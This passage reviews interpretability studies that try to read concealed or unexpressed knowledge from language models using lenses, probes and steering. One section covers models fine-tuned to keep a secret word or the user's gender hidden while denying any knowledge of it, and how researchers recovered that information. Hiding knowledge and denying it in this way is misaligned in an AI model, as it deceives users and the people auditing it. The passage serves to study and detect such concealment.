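*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), a second study from the same group, largely removes this doubt. The researchers read the hidden states at the markers that open the model's turn, before the model had written a hint. When one model was given the prompt "Clue me in.", the top token was its secret word, "gold". The top 100 also included "gold" in several other languages, related words such as "metal" and "jewelry", and many apologies. The researchers gave such lists to a small language model that had to guess the secret. Its guesses improved with lists from the fine-tuned model,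 but not with lists from the original Gemma.

### Retrained models and harder prompts

In the second study, the researchers also mixed ten unrelated examples into the training data for every example of the game. In an earlier draft, they had fine-tuned the secret-word models without any unrelated chat, but they later concluded that this had biased the hidden states towards the secret and made methods like the lens unrealistically effective. The first study's 20 models were trained only on the game, so its figures of 35% and 75% are probably too high for the same reason.

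No method worked well on the retrained models when prompts directly demanded the word. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 21% for its own method and 4% for the best other interpretability method, which used the logit lens. Its method trains a language model to take hidden states as input and answer questions about them, using about a million examples, none of which involve secret-word models. This resembles Patchscopes with training added, and it carries the same risk that the model interpreting the hidden states supplies the answer itself.

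The fall from 35% to 4% reflects changes in the scoring and the prompts as well as the new training data. The 35% counts a model as solved after one success in ten prompts, while the per-prompt figure, which is comparable to the 4%, is 16.5%. Cywiński and colleagues also point out that a model can refuse to reveal a word without retrieving it, so the hidden states may often not have contained the secret.

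When the model is giving hints, comparing it with the original model helps considerably. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) grouped hidden states from 500 game transcripts per model and kept the groups that contained no states from the original Gemma. It then ranked the vocabulary by similarity to each group's average. In 17 of 21 models, at least one group had the secret word among its top four tokens, and in 12 the word ranked first. Each group gives the method another chance to find the word, so these figures are not directly comparable with the lens's top five.

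Comparing only the final outputs of the original and fine-tuned models gave a less exact answer. *Diff Mining* (2026) looked for tokens whose output scores had risen through fine-tuning. For the model whose secret word was "smile", it found "selfies" and "photographs". *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) turned the difference between the two models' hidden states into written descriptions. For every secret-word model built on Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, these descriptions included terms about the game, such as "secret word" or "hint". They may be more useful to someone who doesn't yet suspect a secret, because they reveal what the model is doing.

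### Why an avoided word suits the lens

Each secret in the first study is a common English noun with its own token, so the lens has a row for it. Almost every hint also depends on the word, so there are many positions to search with the lens. Anya's employer is one of hundreds of thousands of planted facts, and the model does not need to retrieve it until the text turns to her work.

More importantly, the secret word is often a natural next word. In the "smile" model, its probability tended to peak at words like "a" and "the", where a noun could follow. The lens is designed to detect such candidates for the next word. Fine-tuning only has to keep the word out of the output, and if later layers do that, the lens can still find the word in earlier layers.

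The avoidance seems to apply mainly to the English token. When Cywiński and colleagues started the "gold" model's reply with a promise to reveal the word, the model usually gave a wrong word. It revealed the secret word much more often when they used the same opening but asked for the word in another language. They suggest that training had suppressed the token but not the concept. A tuned lens fitted to this model's outputs during the game could miss the English word, because it would learn to reproduce the suppression.

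A trained probe would be awkward to use here because it needs hidden states labelled with secret words, presumably from other models trained on the same game. It could output "smile" only if one of those models had that secret, whereas the lens can show a word that no researcher had proposed. A probe is easier to use for Anya's employer, because Allen-Zhu and Li know all 263 companies and can train it on some people and test it on others.

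Even so, someone has to recognise the secret in the lens's output. The list for "gold" also contained "Sorry", "medal" and "silver", and the language model that did the guessing had been told to look for one secret word. Without that information, it would have had little reason to choose "gold" over the other words.

Cywiński and colleagues also trained models to answer as if the user were a woman, or a man, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. The logit lens ranked words for the correct gender highest, but words for the other gender also appeared in its lists. A simpler projection, which compares hidden states directly with the token vectors, often ranked female words above male ones in the male version. Because the two possible answers are known in advance, a probe trained on labelled examples, such as chats in which users state their gender, might separate them better.

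## Does a probe find answers that the model's own output scores do not?

A trained probe adds little if the model's output scores already reveal the same fact. Those scores also cover answers the model doesn't write. For example, a model that writes "BMW" also gives some probability to "Volvo", and a researcher can ask it whether "Volvo" is correct. Two papers compared probes with such scores and seem to disagree. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe ranked answers to factual questions much better than the output scores did, and called the difference hidden knowledge. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that on logic problems the output scores already contained most of what a probe could detect.

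### Ranking the answers to one question

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks possible answers. Let $A$ be the correct answers to a question, $B$ the incorrect ones, and $S$ the method's score. The knowledge score is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{b\in B}\mathbf{1}[S(a) > S(b)]$$

This works like AUC, except that it only compares answers to the same question. Detecting easy questions does not improve a probe's result, because it raises the scores of right and wrong answers alike.

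They compared a linear probe with three scores from the model's output. The first is the probability that the model writes the answer, and the second is that probability adjusted for the answer's length. For the third, the verification score, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer and asked it to reply A for correct or B for incorrect. The score is the probability of A when only those two letters are allowed.

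One of their questions asks which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Verification score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
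| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The model is more likely to write "Volvo" than three of the incorrect answers, but it is not more likely to write "Volvo Buses" than any of them. The verification score ranks more pairs correctly, although it ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group", which counts as a failure. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly. However, it gives every answer a probability below one half, so it would reject all six if used as a plain yes/no classifier.

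### A 40% gap on factual questions

The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because each question has one clear answer among many possible ones. For each of about 1,700 test questions, they took the model's most likely answer and sampled 1,000 more. They added the true answer for the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced it. A different language model then labelled each answer as correct or incorrect.

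The probe reads the model's hidden state after the question and a proposed answer. It was trained on one right and one wrong answer to each of 2,000 other questions, all of which the model answers correctly. If the wrong answers had come mainly from questions the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect unfamiliar questions instead of wrong answers.

On average, the probe's knowledge score was 40% higher than that of the best output score (for example, 0.7 instead of 0.5). The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. It was statistically significant for all 12 combinations of model and relation. The best output score was always the verification score.

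The probe's advantage was smaller when it was used to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. Averaged over the three models, the model's most likely answer was correct for 21.2% of questions. Choosing the sample that the model was most likely to write raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. For Gemma, which had the largest gap in ranking, the probe beat the writing probability by only half a percentage point. Gekhman and colleagues don't report results for the verification score on this task.

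### Answers that never came up in 1,000 samples

For 56% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers added the true answer so that the probe could rank it too. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% when they also required the model's probability of generating the answer to be below 1%. The spouse questions have more than 200 labelled answers each on average, so luck would rarely put the right one first.

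"Never generated" refers to a prompt that asks for the answer straight away. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 1,000 questions about the same four relations and let them reason first. With reasoning, the models found correct answers more often, even when a question counted as solved if any of 100 samples was right. In one test, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated many times. Its accuracy on a single attempt rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. Some of that gain came from switching on the reasoning mode, but many copies of the sentence helped more than one copy did. The filler contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from the weights.

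Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may often bring out knowledge that seems hidden. They also found that models have trouble answering questions that reverse the usual order of a fact, but when given several options, they recognise the right answer as easily as they do for ordinary questions. So a model's failure to generate an answer doesn't mean that only a probe can find it.

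### A model that answers YES to everything

Villuri and colleagues asked the language model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, usually one that turned a positive statement into a negative one or the reverse. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

A linear probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The conclusions came from 30 logical structures, and each test used a structure that the probe had not seen in training. The usual interpretation is that the model contained a great deal of information that did not appear in its output.

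But YES is only the token with the higher score. The logit margin keeps the difference between the two scores:

$$m = (w_{\mathrm{YES}} - w_{\mathrm{NO}})\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, and the two $w$ vectors are rows of the unembedding matrix, so the margin is a logit lens at the last layer, restricted to two tokens. It reached an AUC of 0.887 without any training.

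For example, suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 2 and 1. The model answers YES to all four because every margin is positive, even though both valid conclusions rank above both invalid ones. Requiring a margin above 3 for a YES would make all four answers correct.

The model's real margins were also all positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 of the structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and needed no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect, moving the average margin close to zero and raising accuracy to 81.4%.

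The probe's advantage over the margin was much smaller in larger models:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, free answer (%) | 50.0 | 93.2 | 84.8 |
| Accuracy, only YES or NO allowed (%) | 50.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Logit margin, AUC | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe, AUC | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's advantage in AUC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 4-billion one when answering freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Its threshold was already well placed.

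The probe's advantage of 0.008 is small, but the margin's AUC was already close to perfect. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes dividing a probe's gain over a simpler baseline by the largest possible gain. By this measure, with the margin as the baseline and a perfect AUC as the limit, the probe achieves about two thirds of the possible gain at 0.6 billion parameters and about 40% at 8 billion. The 40% figure is imprecise because the confidence interval for the gain nearly reaches zero. At 4 billion parameters, though, the probe was right on 63% of the conclusions that the model got wrong.

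Some of the probe's advantage may not come from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Nobody can check a conclusion without its premises, so much of the score must come from how plausible the conclusion sounds. A probe can also learn from its labels that negated sentences are often the false ones, while the logit margin isn't trained on labels. When the false conclusion used the same words as the true one with the roles swapped, the probe scored only 0.592 without premises but 0.915 with them, so in those cases the hidden states must contain information about whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

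### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

If a model's answers are no better than chance, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three explanations.

| Outcome | Logit margin | Probe | What could improve the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High AUC | High AUC | A different threshold, or worked examples |
| Concealed | AUC near 0.5 | High AUC | Reading or changing the hidden states |
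| Absent | Low AUC | Low AUC | Neither |

Version two of the toy model in the first section is a case of concealment, because no row of its unembedding matrix uses the number that holds the capital. The 0.6-billion-parameter model is mostly miscalibrated on logic problems. "Absent" means only that a linear probe found nothing.

The researchers tested the scheme on a maze task in which the candidate answer alone doesn't reveal whether it is correct. An ant starts at the origin and follows a list of moves, and the model has to classify a stated final position as correct or incorrect. For the moves "move 3 units left; move 2 units up", the correct position is (−3, 2). Every false answer is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of moves, so exactly the same positions appear among the correct and incorrect answers. A probe given only the stated position scored 0.500.

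The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581. The model apparently couldn't follow such paths, and the test correctly detected almost nothing. This is good evidence that having enough labels does not by itself give the probe a high score.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. That gap is larger than the one on the logic problems, even though answers to this task can't be judged by plausibility. Changing the threshold could help little, because the margin ranks the answers so poorly. The paper's cleanest comparison therefore looks most like concealment, so the paper's general conclusion that little is hidden seems too strong, at least for a small model.

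### When the text of the answer is enough

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write the conclusion themselves, which is closer to how most studies collect answers. They trained a simple classifier on ten features of the text, such as its length, format and completeness, and compared it with a probe on the hidden states. With labels from two language-model judges, the text classifier reached an AUC of 0.947 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the probe reached 0.818. A more lenient definition of correctness gave 0.970 and 0.837. The models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, so a classifier could detect many errors without checking the logic.

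Another baseline used four measures of the problem's difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt. Before the model started writing, this baseline predicted the model's success better than any probe did.

Labels can also create a false signal. The researchers first marked an answer as correct if it shared enough keywords with the true conclusion. Longer answers contain more keywords, so a probe that detects length will appear to detect correctness. Testing on new logical structures doesn't expose the mistake, because longer answers contain more keywords there too. With these labels, the text features scored 0.870 and the probe 0.856. When the judges replaced the keyword rule, the share of answers marked correct under the strict definition fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

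*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found the same kind of problem with factual questions. Many studies label answers by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer and balances its share of each text. Suppose the reference is "Volvo Buses" and the model writes "The Volvo B58 was a bus chassis produced by Volvo Buses of Sweden". The shared sequence has two words, the reply has 13 and the reference has two, so the score is

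$$\frac{2 \times 2}{13 + 2} = 0.27.$$

With the usual cut-off of 0.3, this correct answer counts as wrong. "Volvo Trucks" scores 0.5 and counts as right.

For Mistral 7B on one set of questions, a method that uses the model's own uncertainty had an AUC of 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with labels from a language-model judge. With the same change of labels, the AUC of a measure computed from hidden states fell from 0.925 to 0.678. Simple statistics about answer length often did as well as the more complicated methods. None of these methods was a trained probe, but a probe trained on ROUGE-L labels would have even more opportunity to learn about length.

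### Text and label errors in the hidden-knowledge study

Gekhman and colleagues graded answers with a judge model, using separate instructions for each relation, rather than by word overlap. They estimated that exact matching would have found only 19% to 40% of the correct answers. After checking 1,080 of the judge's decisions by hand, they estimated that 91% to 100% of the answers it accepted were correct, depending on the relation.

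They found no mistakes among the 540 rejected answers they checked, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.5%. The judge rejected 311,000 answers to spouse questions, so at that rate it could have missed about 1,700 correct ones, compared with about 3,400 that it or exact matching found. For some of the 9% of questions with a "never generated" answer, the model may therefore have written a correct variant that the judge rejected.

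More seriously, the study has no classifier trained on the text of the answers. The added true answers come from a database, while the answers they are compared with come from the model. In training, the probe's correct examples all matched a database answer exactly. Its wrong examples were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. The probe could therefore have learned to prefer names written in the database's style. That would help it most with the 9%, which depend entirely on added answers.

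The name in the question might also help the probe. In the Volvo example, only the two correct answers contain "Volvo", so a method that favoured words shared with the question would also have ranked all eight pairs correctly. Gekhman and colleagues did remove questions that contained the full answer from both the training and test data, so the probe had fewer chances to learn this rule.

A simple control would be to include the true answers to several other questions among each question's wrong candidates, for example the spouses of other people. The style of the name would then no longer identify the right answer. If a probe still ranked the right answer first, that would be much stronger evidence of a stored fact.

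### How much of the logic result applies to facts

Gekhman and colleagues' verification score rises whenever the logit margin between the letters A and B rises, so the two give the same ranking. Villuri and colleagues are therefore not quite right that earlier work left out the logit margin as a baseline.

The threshold explanation doesn't apply to the 40% gap either. Raising all of a question's verification scores by the same amount would change how many answers the model accepts but not the order of the answers, and the knowledge score depends only on order. The jump from 50% to 81% is a reason for caution about studies that compare a probe with the model's yes/no answers. For ranking, the relevant results are the probe's advantages of 0.076 and 0.008 in AUC.

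Those advantages were on logic problems, where a model has to work out an answer from the prompt. There is some evidence that facts behave differently. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Hidden states from a different model usually worked about as well as the model's own. The exception was factual questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, where the model's own states did better by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC, averaged over layers, and the advantage grew in later layers. Selecting questions this way favours a model's own states, because any sign that the other model will succeed now points to the wrong prediction, but the model's own states had no advantage on mathematics problems selected in the same way.

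An older paper, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), compares the two methods fairly directly on facts. It tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on science exam questions with one right and one wrong answer. The answer that GPT-J rated more probable was correct 84.1% of the time, and a probe was correct 88.6% of the time. Using a single threshold for all questions can't explain this difference, because both methods only had to rank two answers. On a set of true and false statements, the model's answers were correct 50.4% of the time, barely better than chance, and the probe's were correct 71.0% of the time. That larger gap might be partly a threshold problem like the one Villuri and colleagues found, but the paper doesn't report an AUC for the output scores, which would help to check this.

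The wording of the verification prompt could also matter. Villuri and colleagues tried a version in which B meant a conclusion was valid and A meant it was invalid. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, which means it almost always ranked invalid conclusions above valid ones. Reversing the sign of the margin would fix this without a new threshold or access to the hidden states, so none of their three outcomes covers this case. Gekhman and colleagues used A for correct, which is more natural, and their score clearly worked. But a prompt that asked for YES or NO might have ranked the answers better and narrowed the gap between the score and the probe.

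The probe also learned from 2,000 labelled questions, while the output scores used none. Under Gekhman and colleagues' definition, hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible method based on output scores, but they tested only three. A small classifier trained on those three scores would have been a fairer comparison. The study's result is good evidence that a probe can rank stored facts better than the usual output scores, but the size of the gap could easily change with better baselines.

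### Separate probes for the right answer and the chosen answer

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) trained two linear probes on the same hidden states. The knowledge probe predicts which option is correct, and the prediction probe predicts which option the model will choose. The table shows how much more accurate the knowledge probe was than the model's own choice.

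| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Probe's gain (points) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Probe's gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58.8 | 21.3 | 56.7 | 19.6 |
| BBQ (stereotypes about age) | 83.2 | 9.3 | 59.9 | 29.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 47.8 | 2.5 | 32.6 | 4.1 |
| MMLU, humanities | 59.9 | 2.6 | 58.6 | 3.4 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 65.2 | 0.2 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
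| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.9 | 0.0 | 85.0 | 0.2 |

Much of the two largest gains, on BBQ and TruthfulQA, may come from patterns in the labels used to train the probes. In about half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. Llama chose that option in 13% to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on BBQ can learn that this option is often right in the benchmark. The TruthfulQA probe could similarly have learned to prefer cautious answers to striking ones.

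Park and colleagues treat each probe's weights as a set of directions in the hidden state and measure the angle between the two sets. The angle was 60 to 80 degrees in the middle layers and approached 90 degrees in later layers, about the angle between two random sets. For Llama, the angle was larger on benchmarks where the knowledge probe and the model disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.976 over eight benchmarks. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.619, which was not statistically significant. A link between disagreement and angle is to be expected, because when a model nearly always chooses the right option, both probes train on nearly the same labels and should end up with similar weights.

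The researchers also changed the hidden state while the model was running, so that its answer would follow the knowledge probe:

$$h' = h + W(W^\top W)^{-1}(s_{\mathrm{know}} - s_{\mathrm{pred}})$$

$W$ contains the prediction probe's weights, and the two $s$ vectors are the probes' scores for the options. After this change, the prediction probe gives the scores that the knowledge probe gave before. Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the knowledge probe's 76.3%. This shows that later layers use the directions that the prediction probe found. It doesn't show that the model stored the right answers, because the method inserts the knowledge probe's scores, which also reflect anything that probe learned from its labels. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without options, the same method raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

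For stored facts, the small gains on MMLU and ARC are more relevant. The probe found almost nothing there that the models' own choices didn't already express, even though both models still got many of the questions wrong. This seems inconsistent with a 40% gap, but a multiple-choice prompt includes all the options, whereas Gekhman and colleagues asked the model to verify each answer separately. Gemma gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.980 in that setting, and it might have chosen correctly between them if the prompt had included both.

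## True answers behind a false premise: the Jacobian lens and a trained probe compared

Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, usually corrects a false statement when asked for the truth. But when a question assumes the falsehood, as in "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?", the model tends to answer as if it were true. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) searched the model's hidden states for the right answer in cases where it had answered wrongly. A vocabulary projection called the Jacobian lens found the right answer in 25 of 29 cases, and a trained probe detected the false premise in at most 18. These numbers measure different things, though, and the researchers didn't check how often the lens shows a name that is merely connected with the subject.

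### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the lens at the AI company Anthropic in July 2026. Like Hernandez and colleagues' linear maps, it uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change to a hidden state changes the final one. Those maps averaged the Jacobian over about eight examples of one relation. Gurnee and colleagues average over 1,000 passages of ordinary text, so their matrix isn't specific to any relation:

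$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's state at the same position or a later one. Each layer has one matrix. To read a hidden state, we multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's own output step:

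$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Computing $J_\ell$ requires no labels, but each passage takes one backward pass through the model for every number in the hidden state.

Version two of the toy model, where the third number holds the capital, shows the effect of averaging. Suppose a later layer adds the third number to the first, but only when the text calls for a capital, which happens in one passage out of ten. The average matrix then adds a tenth of the third number to the first. The France state (0, 1, 2) becomes (0.2, 1, 2), and the scores are 0.2 for Paris, −0.2 for Rome and 1 for "the". Paris now ranks above Rome, though still below "the", whereas the logit lens gave both cities the same score. For Italy, Rome ranks above Paris. A token can therefore be informative without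 ranking first, which is why people who use this lens usually look at the top ten tokens or more.

Because the average includes later positions, the lens also shows words that the state makes the model more likely to output later. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) explains why this helps with facts. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts about him at the word "Jordan", including his links to basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which of them will be relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word there but a plausible later one. In Nanda's reading of the Anthropic paper's tests, later positions account for most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens.

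The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the final output and often skips ahead to it, is more closely related to the Jacobian lens than it seems. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the averaged Jacobian approximates the best linear readout, with errors that depend on how non-linear the later layers are and how far the hidden states depart from a normal distribution. Without these errors, the Jacobian lens would presumably skip ahead too, so the evidence that it doesn't comes from experiments.

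### Facts in Claude and in Qwen

Most of that evidence comes from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For example, when the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" at intermediate layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

To test whether the model used this, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" inside the hidden state. Each token $w$ has its own direction under the lens. Apart from the normalisation, it is

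$$v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

where $u_w$ is the token's row in $W_U$. The dot product of $v_w$ with the hidden state gives the token's score, so this lens too is a linear probe with one direction per token. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the state contained, swapped the two amounts and left everything else alone. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

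The "spider" direction might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case swapping the animals would prove little. The researchers therefore swapped the answers directly as well. The animal swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then worked out how many legs it has.

The researchers also swapped the subject of simple facts, for example France for China in prompts about capitals, languages and continents. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps produced the right answer for the new subject. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps between countries almost always worked, but swaps between number words never did at normal strength.

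Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote his review at Anthropic's invitation and repeated several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. He replicated the results for multilingual prompts and typing errors, but on two-step facts, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects that his questions were too easy and that pairs like France and Paris were linearly related, so the model could go from "French" and "capital city" to Paris without a separate step. He could not replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments, and thinks his own mistakes or a weaker model may be the reason.

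### What the lens can miss

Gurnee and colleagues list several limits of the Jacobian lens. Like the other lenses, it can detect only concepts that have a single token. Its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even in later layers they can't make sense of some of the top tokens.

Models can also use information the lens doesn't show. When the researchers removed the ten strongest token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say, Sonnet's scores on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU barely changed. Its scores on TriviaQA, where it has to produce the answer itself, fell well below those of the smaller Haiku. So recognising a fact among several options seems to depend much less on these directions than recalling it does.

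Probes don't need the information to be in that form. Gurnee and colleagues built a simple probe for verb tense and removed the part of it that the strongest token directions could account for. Past-tense sentences still raised the probe's score by about six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens's ranking. When they asked the model to imagine that a present-tense sentence was in the past, "past" rose in the lens's ranking, but the probe's score hardly changed.

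The outside reviewers were more concerned about overreporting. Nanda expects "many false positives" and would like data on how often they occur. He considers the lens more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, with colleagues, question the estimate that a hidden state holds about 25 active concepts at once in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They point out that reading the state through output tokens may inflate this number, because several tokens can describe one idea.

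### Twenty-five facts and five ways to get them wrong

Davide and Collovà paired each of 25 facts with a matching falsehood and presented each falsehood in five ways, all in Italian. Four framings state the falsehood openly, as a false premise, a leading question, an appeal to what everyone believes or a claim from an invented source, and then ask for the truth. Minerva got only 11 of these 100 prompts wrong, so its weights must store most of the facts. The fifth framing presupposes the falsehood, as in the question about London, and Minerva got 18 of these 25 prompts wrong. The difference from each of the other framings is statistically significant (p ≤ 0.0013).

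The paper says that the question stays the same across the framings, but its examples don't fit this. "How many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" doesn't ask for the capital, so the model may fail because the falsehood is presupposed or because the question doesn't ask for the correct name. One of the falsehoods is also doubtful. The prompt asks how many litres of blood the liver filters each day, and the expected correction is the kidneys, but the liver does filter blood. That item accounts for four of the 29 errors.

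For each error, Davide and Collovà checked whether the true answer, such as "Paris", was among the Jacobian lens's ten highest-ranked tokens at any of layers 19 to 29. They did the same with the logit lens. The probe was a logistic regression trained on 640 prompts about 64 other facts. Every prompt with a false premise was paired with one that differed only in containing the true name, so the probe couldn't succeed by recognising the framing. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, where it scored 77% on facts it had not seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. In layers 19 to 29, its accuracy was only about 61%.

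| Method | Detected, of 29 errors | Disagreements with the Jacobian lens | p value | False alarms, of 20 true premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 25 | | | Not measured |
| Logit lens | 21 | 4 to 0 | 0.125 | Not measured |
| Probe, layer 10 | 18 | 11 to 4 | 0.118 | 4 |
| Probe, layer 28 | 14 | 14 to 3 | 0.013 | 5 |

The third column counts the errors that only one of the two methods detected, with the Jacobian lens's count first. The p values come from McNemar's test, which uses only these disagreements. With four disagreements, even a 4 to 0 split can't be significant at the 5% level, because four flips of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight.

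Only the comparison with the probe at layer 28 is significant, and it is unfair because layer 28 comes from the range chosen for the lens. A researcher using only the training facts would have picked layer 10. The test also treats the 29 errors as independent, although ten of them involve the kidneys, the *Divine Comedy* or the *Mona Lisa*, so the true p values are probably higher.

### A false premise and a true name

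Even with a larger sample, 25 against 18 wouldn't show that the lens is better at finding stored facts, because the probe is used to detect whether a premise is false, while the lens test checks whether one particular word appears near the top of a list. A model could represent that London isn't the capital of France without retrieving "Paris", and then the probe would be right and the lens would find nothing. It could also retrieve "Paris" because the prompt mentions France, without ever comparing it with the claim about London. That would count as a success for the lens, and the probe would correctly find no sign that the model had detected the mistake.

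The probe's false alarms make its result look worse than the lens's, but they also let us interpret it. At layer 10, the probe flagged 62% of the errors and 20% of the true premises. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.008, again treating the errors as independent). At layer 28, it flagged 48% and 25%, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.14). So the probe detects something about false premises at layer 10, but there is little evidence that it does at layer 28.

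Davide and Collovà say they give no false-alarm rate for the lenses because a lens returns a rank instead of a decision. But they count a true answer as "present" when it ranks in the top ten, which is a decision, so one can count how often a wrong answer also ranks in the top ten. The 20 true-premise prompts can't be used for this because their premises already contain the true name. If the prompt says that Paris is the capital of France, finding "Paris" in the hidden state is not evidence that the model stores that fact.

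### Removing the lens direction and the probe direction

Davide and Collovà then tried to restore the true answers. They took the 25 errors where the lens had found the truth and removed the direction of the false answer, such as "London", from the hidden states. If $\hat v$ is that direction scaled to length one, the change is

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat v)\,\hat v$$

The researchers made this change at every position in layers 19 to 29 and let the model answer again. Two people judged the results for the false answer's direction and a random direction, without knowing which had been removed. For the other directions, the researchers relied on an automatic check or on how few outputs changed.

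| Direction removed | Answers corrected, of 25 | Outputs changed, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| False answer | 11 | 22 |
| Random direction | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 3 |
| True answer | 0 | 12 |
| Probe's direction | 0 | 3 |

The difference between 11 and 0 is significant (p = 0.001), but three answers got worse and five improved only partly. In 84% of cases, the judges agreed on whether an answer was corrected. They at first counted 13 and 11 corrections.

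The Jacobian gave no advantage here. By the automatic check, removing the false token's lens direction brought back the true name in 13 cases, and removing its plain row of the unembedding matrix did so in 12.

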